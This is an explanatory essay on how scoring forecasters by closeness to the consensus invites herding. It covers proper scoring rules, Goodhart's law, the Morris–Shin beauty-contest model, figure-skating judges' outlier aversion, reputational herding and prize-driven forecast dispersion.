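# Scoring Forecasters Against Other Forecasts: Why It Invites Imitation and How to Prevent It

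## Forecast scores and the stand-ins used for outcomes

Forecasters estimate things like how likely a party is to win an election, how fast an economy will grow, or how many people an epidemic will kill. People usually want to know how good these forecasts are so they can reward the forecasters or decide whose advice to take next time. The obvious test is to compare each forecast with what happens. Tournament organisers, employers and compilers of rankings also measure forecasters against one another, and some use other people's forecasts in place of the outcome.

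There is a sound reason to score forecasters against the consensus, the average or median of many people's forecasts on a question. The consensus tends to be more accurate than most of the individuals behind it, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes of the forecasts on that public forecasting site, so a forecaster who lands near it has often done sensible work. But when a reward depends on landing there, a forecaster can gain by guessing what the others will say, whatever he or she believes about the event. The size of this problem depends on the exact score, and scores that sound alike can create quite different incentives.

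### Scoring a probability against what happened

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. The best-known way to score one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950: code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the outcome from the forecast, and square the difference. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some sites add up the squared differences for "yes" and for "no", as GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains for Good Judgment Open, another public site. That doubles every score on a yes/no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

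Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the mathematics by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025). A small example shows that he found one. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her score will be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.16 on average. If she reports 0.6 instead, the two possible scores become 0.16 and 0.36, and her expected score rises to 0.20, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

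The same sum works for any belief *p* and any report *r*:

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can lower it. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. An outcome score, which compares a forecast with what happened, is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

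Many scores that look reasonable fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster assigned to whatever happened, where higher is better. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecaster says 17% and has an expected score of 0.72. Saying 5% instead would raise the expected score to 0.80, so the score rewards exaggeration.

Strictly proper scoring rules all give the same best report, but they can rank two forecasters differently when both are wrong. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares forecasts of 0.79 and 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.7. The Brier score favours 0.79, which is nearer the true probability. The logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, favours 0.6 because it penalises confident mistakes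 more heavily.

Proper scoring rules also don't make averages comparable across different sets of questions. Even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.09 on an event with probability 0.1, so someone who wants a good average can avoid questions like the coin toss. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to protect it should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knows that probability exactly. This is one reason to score forecasters against each other, since a poor score should count for less on a question that everyone found hard.

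### When the outcome is late, noisy or missing

The organiser needs outcomes to compute these scores, and often he does not have them in time. Witkowski and colleagues mention the question of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, where few forecasters would wait years to be paid, and an intelligence agency that needs to choose between candidates before enough of their forecasts can be scored. An American presidential election poses a milder version of the problem. An organiser might like to give more weight to the forecasters who are doing well, but voting in all fifty states closes on the same day, so he learns which forecasters were accurate too late to use that information.

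Scores are also noisy, even after a question resolves, so it takes many questions to show which forecaster is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster says 0.8 while another says 0.95. The second is overconfident and has the worse expected Brier score, about 0.18 against 0.16. Yet she gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues tested how consistently 30 resolved questions identify the better of two forecasters, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament that supplied geopolitical forecasts to the United States intelligence community. They took pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, drew two sets of 30 resolved questions, and checked which forecaster had the better average score on each set. The two sets agreed on the winner 71% of the time. If each set identifies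 the truly better forecaster with probability *c*, independently of the other set, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)², so 71% agreement implies that *c* is about 0.82. Even after 30 resolved questions, which is a lot to ask of a job applicant, nearly one comparison in five would therefore favour the worse forecaster. This figure is a rough guide, because it comes from people who answered an unusually large number of questions in one tournament and would change with how much forecasters differ in skill.

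Some forecasts can't be scored against outcomes, however long one waits. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, wanted forecasts of how various government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. One could ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many if it does not, but only one of those will happen, so the other forecast can't be scored. The forecast that can be scored is not much use by itself either. A government may impose a mandate because deaths are already rising, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives could still reasonably predict more deaths with the mandate than without it. Forecasts about the distant future have the same problem in practice, since nobody now forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century can expect to see the answer.

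### Three scores that use other people's forecasts

An organiser in any of these positions may use other forecasters' predictions to score a forecast. There are at least three ways to do this, and people easily confuse them because each involves a comparison with the crowd.

A deviation score gets worse as a forecast moves away from the consensus. The simplest version is the squared distance between the two. The score doesn't depend on the outcome, so the organiser can compute it on the day the forecasts arrive.

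A relative-error score is a forecaster's outcome score minus the average outcome score of the other forecasters. Calculating it requires the outcome, and the other forecasts only set the baseline for the question. GJ Open ranks its members in roughly this way, but it subtracts the median of the crowd's Brier scores instead of the average and multiplies the result by the share of days the member had an active forecast. Metaculus's Peer score also compares a forecaster with the others, using logarithmic scores.

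The remaining score is for a different question, in which the organiser asks a forecaster to predict other people's forecasts and compares the prediction with their actual forecasts. Karger and colleagues divide their forecasters into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize decreases as the squared distance between the prediction and that median increases.

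The table compares the three for the forecaster from before, who believes that the event has probability 0.8. She suspects that the others have missed something she has read and guesses that their average will be 0.65, but they all report 0.6. The table assumes that she answers every question sincerely, and lower is better in every row.

| Score | What the organiser asks her | Her sincere answer | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
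|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | How likely is the event? | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Deviation score | How likely is the event? | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Relative-error score | How likely is the event? | 0.8 | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| Score for predicting others | What will the others say on average? | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

(The deviation score matches her Brier score in one column only because 0.8 happens to lie equally far from 0.6 and from 1.)

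If she instead reports 0.6 like everyone else, her deviation score improves from 0.04 to a perfect 0. Her relative-error score also becomes 0, but this is worse than the average of −0.04 she expected from reporting her true belief (−0.12 with probability 0.8 and +0.28 with probability 0.2). The two scores therefore give her opposite incentives, although both grade her "against the crowd".

The relative-error score does not change a forecaster's best report, because she cannot affect the number the organiser subtracts. That number is the other forecasters' average score, which depends only on the outcome once they have reported. Waghmare and Ziegel show that adding such a quantity to a proper scoring rule gives an equivalent rule with the same best report. A deviation score can change her best report, because she minimises her expected squared distance from the consensus by reporting what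 she expects the consensus to be.

Copying can still help a forecaster a little under a relative-error score. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who reports the average forecast never gets a worse Brier score than the others' average, so a person who knows nothing about a question does better by copying than by leaving it blank. I would not call that dishonest, since she has no better estimate to conceal, but her forecast adds nothing to what the crowd already knew. They also point out a cruder trick, opening puppet accounts and submitting bad forecasts from them, which makes everyone else who answered the same question look better by comparison.

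Sempere and Lawsen prove that the full scoring rule on Good Judgment Open is not proper. In some cases, a forecaster with correct beliefs can expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she believes. Metaculus describes one way such faults arise. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve early only as "yes", so a site that averages scores over just the days before resolution would reward forecasters for starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

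The score for predicting others can use the same arithmetic as a deviation score, but the answer means something different. A report of 0.65 misstates the forecaster's belief if the organiser asks for her view of the event and pays her for closeness to the others' forecasts, whereas it is an honest answer if he asks what the others will say. In the second case, he makes a mistake only if he treats 0.65 as her probability for the event without some reason to think that her prediction of the others matches her own view.

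### Goodhart's law

In the deviation score, the consensus is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. The general warning about proxies is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later, better-known version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, independently reached much the same conclusion about social statistics and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), did so before Goodhart.

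El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further no longer helps the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. A tournament that rewards forecasts for being close to other forecasts would show the weak form if closer forecasts stopped being more accurate, and the strong form if they became less accurate.

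Several mechanisms can produce the collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, which in forecasting is luck. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, recruits from the top 2% of forecasters on the site, as Sempere and Lawsen report. Some of any such group will be there because they were lucky. If skill and luck followed bell curves of equal width, luck would account for half of the average recruit's lead over the field. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest variant to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, suggests Bayes' rule as the natural remedy, which here means lowering a high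 score in proportion to the noise in it.

In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. For example, among forecasters who are between five and twenty points from the consensus, the nearer ones may usually be more accurate, because large departures tend to be blunders. An organiser who notices this might hire the forecasters closest to the consensus. But those at a distance of almost zero may mostly be people who entered the crowd's number because they had no opinion. This can happen even if they didn't know they would be scored on closeness.

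The causal variant arises when the organiser's own intervention breaks the link between closeness to the consensus and accuracy. Suppose he has seen that well-read forecasters are both accurate and close to the consensus. To encourage closeness, he trims every submitted forecast to within ten points of the crowd before storing it. Every stored distance is now small, but nobody has read anything more, and the distances no longer distinguish the well-read from the rest as they used to.

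In the last variant, the adversarial one, someone with their own aims reacts to the measure. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.8 reports 0.65 after learning that her pay depends on closeness to the consensus. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases with an incentive the "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Her report of 0.65 does similar damage, because the consensus loses the information behind her belief of 0.8.

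Only the adversarial variant involves forecasters responding to the score. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, and the causal variant requires the organiser to intervene, so all three could spoil a tournament even if every forecaster were sincere. Some readers doubt that the variants belong under one name. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional variant does not feel like anything the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection seems historically fair, because Goodhart was writing about control.

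The separation is still useful to anyone designing a forecasting score, because the remedies differ. Asking more questions reduces the luck in a ranking, but a forecaster whom the organiser pays for closeness will shade her reports on the extra questions too. One variant can also worsen another. Once closeness earns money, informed people join the uninformed at a distance of almost zero, so an organiser who hires from the top of the ranking is even less able to tell them apart.

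## What forecasters report when they are paid for closeness

Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster by a deviation score, and she has to report before she knows the consensus. Write *m* for the consensus she expects and *r* for her report. With squared distances,

expected deviation score = (variance of the consensus) + (*r* − *m*)²

The variance reflects how unsure she is about what the others will say, and her report can't change it. The other term is zero when *r* equals *m*. If she believes the event has probability 0.8 and expects the others to average 0.6, she does best by reporting 0.6.

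Her belief of 0.8 is not in the formula, so it matters only as a clue to what the others will say. If she reached 0.8 by reading a front-page story, she should expect the others to have read it too, and raise *m*. If she reached it through a private phone call, the call does not help her score. Honest reporting would lower her expected score unless she expected the consensus to match her own belief, and some repairs to the score work by making that condition approximately true.

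Few organisers would ignore accuracy altogether. Suppose this one gives closeness a weight *L* between 0 and 1 and gives the Brier score the remaining 1 − *L*. Leaving out the terms she can't change, a forecaster with belief *p* now wants to minimise

(1 − *L*)(*r* − *p*)² + *L*(*r* − *m*)²

and her best report is

*r* = (1 − *L*)*p* + *Lm*

With *L* = 0.5 she reports 0.7, halfway between her belief and the consensus she expects. Economists call this herding, meaning that she moves her report further towards other reports than her own information justifies.

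Even a small bonus for closeness shifts her best report away from her belief of 0.80. At *L* = 0.1, her best report is 0.78. Moving from 0.80 to 0.79 raises her expected Brier score by only 0.0001 but lowers her expected deviation score by 0.0039. Because a small step away from her belief barely reduces her expected accuracy, any positive weight on closeness makes such a step worthwhile.

### Guessing what everyone else will guess

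The other forecasters are paid the same way, so they are guessing too. In *The General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a similar contest, a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice wins. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she thinks others will pick rather than the ones she finds prettiest, knowing that the others are doing the same.

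Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned the beauty contest into a model with an exact solution. Their players want to be close to the truth and to one another, as under the mixed score above. The model concerns a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, instead of a probability. Every forecaster sees the same public signal, such as the government's estimate, and each also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Each signal equals the true figure plus an independent random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written *a* for the public signal and *b* for every private one.

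An honest forecaster weights the two signals by their precision, so her private signal gets a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*). A forecaster who also wants to be near the others has to predict their forecasts. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, but the public error remains because everyone shares it. The public signal is therefore evidence about both growth and the consensus, so she gives it extra weight. The others do the same, which moves the consensus closer to the public signal and gives her a reason to weight that signal even more.

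This process settles down. If all the others give their private signals a weight of *k*, her best weight is

(1 − *L* + *Lk*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Take *a* = *b* = 1 and *L* = 0.5. If the others were honest, with *k* = 1/2, she would choose 3/8. If they all moved to 3/8, she would choose 11/32, or about 0.34. The steps get smaller and end at 1/3, where her best weight equals everyone else's. In general the weight on private information ends at

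*k* = (1 − *L*)*b* / (*a* + (1 − *L*)*b*)

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of reports in which no forecaster would gain by changing only their own report. The table shows the results for three values of *L* when both precisions are 1 and the crowd is large.

| Weight on closeness (*L*) | Weight on private signal | Variance between forecasters | Squared error of one forecaster | Squared error of the crowd's average |
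|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

To see where the last column comes from, suppose the government estimates growth at 3% and the true figure is 2%. This public signal is off by one point, a typical error when its precision is 1. Honest forecasts would average 2.5%, but the forecasts people report average 2.67% when *L* = 0.5 and 2.83% when *L* = 0.8.

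The forecasters differ only in their private signals, so when they give those signals less weight, their forecasts move closer together. The forecasts also become less accurate, because only the private signals could have corrected the government's mistake. An organiser who looked at the spread of forecasts might well mistake this near-agreement for progress.

He would also lose most of the benefit of asking a crowd. Averaging honest reports cuts the squared error from 0.50 to 0.25, but at *L* = 0.8 averaging cuts it only from 0.72 to 0.69. Rewarding people for matching the consensus removes much of the advantage over individuals that made the consensus a sensible benchmark.

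If the organiser only wants a good average, even honest reports lean too heavily on the public signal, because every forecaster includes the same public error. Morris and Shin calculate that, with *n* forecasters, the organiser would want each to give the private signal a weight of *nb*/(*a* + *nb*). For ten forecasters with equal precisions, that is 10/11, but an honest forecaster uses 1/2. Paying for closeness pushes the weight below 1/2, further from what the organiser wants. Morris and Shin warn that the calculation relies on private errors being independent, whereas real forecasters' private signals often share sources, so their errors would cancel less fully.

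It also doesn't help to subtract everyone's average closeness from each player's, as the model does, so that one player's gain is another's loss. A single forecaster in a large crowd can't noticeably change that average, so her best report stays the same. The same subtraction is harmless in a relative-error score only because the underlying outcome score already rewards honesty.

The model is best known for showing that publishing information can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose *L* = 0.8 and the forecasters are well informed, with a private precision of 20. With no public signal, each has a squared error of 0.05. If the organiser releases an official estimate with a precision of only 1, an honest forecaster would give it a weight of 1/21, but forecasters who want to match one another give it 1/5, and each one's squared error rises to 0.072. The estimate would need a precision of 12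 to bring the error back down to 0.05.

Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply with the same main title, objects that such cases are very special. He finds that more public information is usually good, and that when public and private signals are equally precise, people do better with the public signal than without it. The table is consistent with this, since at *L* = 0.8 a forecaster has a squared error of 0.72, whereas with her private signal alone it would be 1. In the same model, however, the average forecast of a large crowd with no public signal would almost exactly equal the truth, so an organiser who relies on the average rather than on individual forecasts may still prefer to withhold his official estimate until the forecasts are in. Svensson's objection is about whether to publish, and it does not change the weights in the table.

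### When only closeness counts

Morris and Shin require *L* to be below 1, so their model just excludes the pure deviation score, where *L* = 1. With that score, a forecaster's best weight on her private signal is *b*/(*a* + *b*) times the weight the others use, or half their weight when the precisions are equal. If every forecaster wants to use half the weight the others use, the only equilibrium weight is zero.

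Forecasters could instead settle on almost any number. The government's 3% is an obvious choice, but if everyone expects the others to say 5%, each forecaster does best by saying 5%, even if they all privately think growth will be 2%. They would all get perfect scores, and the organiser couldn't tell from those scores whether the number they settled on was sensible.

A cue with no bearing on growth at all could do the coordinating, as long as everyone sees it and expects the others to follow it. Economists call such cues "sunspots". (Morris and Shin pass on an irony that two other economists, Peter Howitt and Preston McAfee, had noted: William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century, thought they really did affect an agricultural economy.)

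If the organiser posts forecasts as they arrive, the last forecaster can enter the average of the others and get a perfect score. She no longer has to guess that average, so the variance term in her expected score disappears as well. This gives everyone a reason to wait. The first forecaster has nothing to copy, but if she expects the rest to copy her, she expects the same score whatever number she enters.

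Under a mixed score, a forecaster who reports late reveals only part of her evidence. Suppose *L* = 0.5, the visible average is 0.6, and she still believes 0.8 after taking the earlier forecasts into account. She reports 0.7. A later forecaster who takes 0.7 as her true belief learns about half of what she could have added.

People also copy earlier forecasts in good faith. Morris and Shin distinguish their model from research on information cascades, in which people sensibly follow those who acted before them. A forecaster who sees ten earlier reports may decide that they contain better evidence than her own and go along with them, even if nobody pays her for closeness. Later forecasters then never learn what her evidence was. The loss of private information is similar in both cases, so we can't tell from a run of matching forecasts alone why people matched.

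### Can a reader undo the shading?

A natural objection is that shading merely disguises what forecasters know, and a reader who knows the payment rule can reverse it. If a forecaster reports 0.7 under *L* = 0.5 and the reader knows that she expected a consensus of 0.6, he can recover her belief:

(0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.8

The same method works on the growth forecasts. At *L* = 0.8, the average report was 2.83%, 0.17 points below the government's 3%. A reader who knows that private signals had a weight of 1/6 can multiply that gap by six to get one point, then subtract it from 3% to get the true figure of 2%. So the objection is right in the model when *L* is known and below 1 and the reports are exact.

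It is much weaker if the reader has to guess *L*. If he thinks *L* is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, he multiplies the gap by three and gets 2.5%, which is still better than the average report. The opposite mistake is worse. If he guesses 0.8 when *L* is really 0.5, the average report is 2.67%, and multiplying the gap by six gives him 1%, which is further off than the average. Such mistakes are easy to make because forecasters may care about closeness for reasons outside their contracts, such as their reputations, and some will care more than others.

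Rounding can keep a reader from recovering the truth even when the reader knows *L*. Suppose signal errors follow bell curves and everyone rounds to a whole percentage point. At *L* = 0.8 the unrounded reports cluster so tightly around 2.83% that about 98% of forecasters enter 3%. The average report is then about 2.98%, and a reader who multiplies its gap from 3% by six gets 2.86%, far from the true 2%. Honest forecasts are spread widely enough for the rounding errors to cancel, so they still average 2.5%, and a reader who doubles the gap still gets 2%.

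When forecasters are paid only for closeness to each other's forecasts, they put no weight on their private signals. Their reports would be the same whatever those signals were, so a reader cannot recover the signals from the reports.

He also can't recover information that forecasters never collected. Private information often takes time or money to collect, and Morris and Shin note that people have less reason to acquire it when they will give it little weight. A forecaster who expects to report something close to the official estimate may skip the research and just read that estimate.

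### The case of the skating judges

Figure skating lets us see how judges behave when officials assess them by how closely their marks match their colleagues' marks. Nobody can check a mark against the true quality of a performance, so officials used agreement with the panel as a sign of good judging. Until the early 2000s, judges gave each performance marks from 0 to 6 for technical merit and artistic impression.

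In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, Lee (2008) examined marks from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003 to see whether judges avoided marks that would make them stand out. He found that they adjusted their marks to reach a target level of agreement with the rest of the panel.

Lee's *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (2004), an earlier version of the study, describes two tests. One follows the same judge from skater to skater, so that a judge's habitual strictness isn't mistaken for a response to the panel. Judges tended to move closer to their colleagues after giving the previous skater a mark far from the panel's, according to Required Elements' *Study* (2008), a skating blog post that quotes the published article. The other test uses a reform that made marks anonymous and introduced a random draw of judges. Lee found that the spread of marks depended on how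 officials assessed the judges. He estimated that agreement removed at least 14% of the information in the marks.

The blog also quotes Lee as finding that judges relied on what they knew before the performance and gave less weight to the skating itself. The beauty-contest model would predict this, because a skater's past results are a public signal and what a judge notices on the ice is closer to a private one.

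Judges may also rely on past results without trying to match the panel, which could explain parts of this. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty used the rules that set the skating order in the second stage of a competition, which make first-stage results conspicuous. He found that judges relied on earlier scores despite explicit instructions not to. If they all rely on the same scores, they will agree more, whoever assesses them.

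Judges may also conform simply because they can see one another's marks. *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, by Cheng and Gonzalez, reviews research in which gymnastics judges adapted to their colleagues' scores, and in which synchronised-swimming judges who knew the others' scores deviated less on later performances. Some of this conformity could be honest learning. A judge who gives 5.2 and sees the rest of the panel give 5.6 may decide she has been marking too strictly and move towards the panel on the next skater. A judge worried about how she will be assessed would do the same.

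Corruption is another source of agreement. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, describes the 2002 Olympics scandal, in which five judges allegedly agreed in advance to rank a Russian pair first. His earlier work had found that skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher marks from the other judges, and that these higher marks made up 70–75% of the total advantage. He suggests vote trading may be the reason. But a deal about particular skaters does not obviously explain why a judge would move towards the panel just after straying from it.

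The reform should help separate these explanations, because anonymity hides who gave an outlying mark, but skating's governing body changed several things at once. Zitzewitz describes how it introduced anonymity and random selection in the 2002–03 season and enlarged the panels at major championships from 9 judges to 14, all after a scandal. A larger panel can by itself change the spread of marks, but Zitzewitz also reports figures for panels of nine before and after the change. On those panels, the gap between the highest mark and the median, relative to the spread of the middle half of the marks, rose from 1.22 to 1.25. That fits with judges becoming less afraid to stand out, but the change is very small.

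The skater-by-skater adjustment is the better evidence that judges avoid being outliers. The reform is weaker evidence that they do so because of the assessments. The 14% figure is harder to interpret, since some of the agreement counted as a loss may have come from judges learning from each other.

### Reasons to discount outliers anyway

An organiser may have good reason to distrust a judge whose marks differ from everyone else's, since some outliers come from bias. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) used 29,383 evaluations by experts from different countries to compare panels that drop the most extreme marks with panels that keep them. Experts gave significantly higher marks to their compatriots on panels that kept every mark, but this favouritism was generally insignificant on panels that dropped the extremes. Trimming does not always remove favouritism, though, as Zitzewitz found that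 skaters with a compatriot on the panel still got higher marks after figure skating adopted a trimmed average.

When a panel drops an extreme mark, an honest judge with an unusual view loses her influence on that performance's score, but her own assessment as a judge need not suffer. She has much less reason to change her mark than a judge whose career depends on agreeing with the other judges.

However, influence can be a reward in itself. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, propose a way of combining forecasts that gives less weight to those far from the others. In their example, three experts give an outcome probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.38, but their method gives 0.32 because the expert at 0.9 gets less weight. They also show that the method suits experts paid by a proper scoring rule, which gives them no reason to shade their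 reports. An expert who mainly wants to move the final number might still wonder whether a more moderate report would move it further.

### Letting the crowd decide what happened

In *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, Rogers (2022) proposes a database called Ex Quaerum for technical questions where only rival specialists can tell whether a prediction came true. Scientists enter probabilities, wait for the research, and then each say whether the answer was yes or no. The system treats the majority's answer as the outcome and scores the forecasts against it.

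In one invented example, a researcher gives a 90% chance that Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024, and a rival gives 10%. Neither can earn points until one of them admits to a bad forecast, so both have a reason to examine the evidence closely.

Rogers worries that forecasters might collude by entering the same forecast. A group of colleagues could all make confident predictions on easy questions to show off their field's predictive power, or make poor forecasts on purpose so that a later result looks surprising and important. His rule therefore gives nobody points on a question when all the forecasts are identical. Colluders could still try to evade the rule by having one member take the other side and concede later.

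The voting stage also partly rewards closeness. Rogers gives smaller rewards when users disagree about the outcome, so a scientist whose forecast fits the majority's verdict earns more points if the verdict is unanimous. If he thinks the majority has misread the data, he loses points by voting against it.

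## How reputation and prizes push forecasts together or apart

Forecasters may imitate one another even when nobody rewards them for agreeing, because an employer who doesn't know how good an analyst is will judge her by her forecasts, including how they compare with everyone else's. A prize for the most accurate forecast tends to push forecasts apart, because a forecaster who says what everyone else says can't beat them.

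### What an employer infers from an outlier

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which he is. A smart manager gets useful private information, while a dumb one gets noise that looks the same to him. After seeing both decisions and how the investment turns out, employers judge how likely each manager is to be smart.

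The model assumes that smart managers tend to observe the same thing, "a piece of the same truth", while dumb managers observe unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). Smart managers therefore often agree even when they are wrong, and disagreement between two managers suggests that at least one of them is dumb.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Ann and Ben each forecast whether a project will succeed, and it is as likely to succeed as to fail. Each forecaster has a 50% chance of being smart. Smart forecasters all get the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, while a dumb forecaster's signal is a coin toss. Ann goes first and forecasts failure, but Ben's signal points to success. If employers assume both forecasts are honest, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that Ben is smart.

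| Ben's forecast | If he turns out to be right | If he turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ann | 64% | 53% |
| Disagrees with Ann | 47% | 20% |

Ann's signal and Ben's cancel out, so Ben thinks success and failure are equally likely. He can expect a reputation of 58% if he agrees with her and 33% if he doesn't. He even looks better being wrong with Ann than being right alone. Keynes said something similar about investors, that it is better for their reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

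Employers who understand this will give Ben no credit for agreeing with Ann. If they expect him to copy her whatever his own signal is, they learn nothing from his forecast and his reputation stays at 50%. He may still hide a signal that differs from hers, because if employers took dissent as a sign of a different signal, dissenting would lower his reputation to 33% on average.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this correlation between smart people's errors. Without it, Ben's reputation would depend only on whether he was right, and he would have no reason to prefer either forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this indifference is a special case. Suppose everyone initially gives success a 55% chance, Ann forecasts success, and Ben's signal points to failure. The two signals cancel again, but success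 remains slightly more likely, so Ben forecasts success too. He would have done the same if his signal had agreed with Ann's, so his forecast doesn't reveal which signal he had.

### Reputation with nobody to copy

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that reputation can distort a forecast even when there is only one forecaster. Unlike Ben, who could follow Ann, this forecaster has only a public expectation and a private signal to combine, as in the growth example of the previous section. Suppose the public expects growth of 3%, her signal is 1%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is then 2%.

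Employers want to know how good the forecaster's signals are. If they believe she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 2% that her signal was 1%, and they will compare that signal with actual growth when the figure comes out. She expects growth of 2%, so she wants them to think her signal was 2%. An honest forecaster with that signal would forecast 2.5%, so she reports 2.5%.

She avoids an outlying forecast because employers would infer an even more outlying signal from it, and such signals are more likely to be bad. She has this incentive because employers are trying to work out how talented she is. If they committed in advance to judging her by the gap between her forecast and actual growth, she would do best to report 2%.

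Her trick stops working once employers know that she reports 2.5% when her signal is 1%, because they can infer the signal from her report. That gives her a reason to shade her forecast further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium fully reveals her signal. In one equilibrium, she reveals only whether it was above or below the public expectation, which in this example means forecasting either 3.56% or 2.44%. These forecasts don't lean towards 3%, but their expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for honest forecasts.

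All this assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how good she is. A forecaster who knows that her signals are precise has a reason to exaggerate, because a good forecaster's honest forecasts differ more from the public expectation than a poor one's. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that concern for reputation makes forecasters cautious when they don't know their own ability, but bold when they know it well enough.

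Laboratory evidence gives this caution some support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had evaluators compare people's reports with what happened and judge how well informed each person was. As the theory predicts, people told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, since there was less of a public expectation to follow. But they also behaved in ways the theory didn't predict.

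### Prizes for the closest forecast

A prize can lead forecasters to give different forecasts even when they all hold the same beliefs. Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied such a contest in 1999. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that when there are very many forecasters, the distribution of their forecasts matches the probability distribution they all believe.

Suppose 100 economists all believe that growth will be 2% with probability 0.5, 1% with probability 0.3 and −1% with probability 0.2. Those who get it right will share $1,000. If they all forecast 2%, each expects $5, since they have a 50% chance of splitting the prize 100 ways. An economist who switches to −1% has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, so she expects $200. Others will follow her, or try 1%, until 50 forecast 2%, 30 forecast 1% and 20 forecast −1%. Everyone then expects $10, and nobody gains by switching. An economist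 who left the largest group for the smallest would share with 20 others and expect only $9.52.

The 20 economists forecasting a recession don't know anything that the rest don't, though a newspaper reader might suppose they do. They would have been just as happy to forecast 2%. But a reader who knows about the prize learns more from this spread than from 100 identical forecasts of 2%, because he can infer from the number of economists forecasting a recession how likely they all think one is.

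Ottaviani and Sørensen add private signals to the contest, so the economists' honest forecasts differ. If growth turns out close to the public expectation of 3%, many forecasters will be close too and will share the prize. A forecaster whose honest forecast is 2% can therefore gain by moving a little further from 3%. The move barely lowers her chance of being right, and if she is right, she shares the prize with fewer rivals.

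If everyone else is honest, she does best to ignore the public expectation and report her raw signal of 1%. But the others exaggerate too, which spreads out their forecasts and weakens her reason to avoid them. With equally precise signals, in equilibrium everyone gives their private signal a weight of 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5. The table compares this with the results under other rewards for a forecaster whose signal is 1%.

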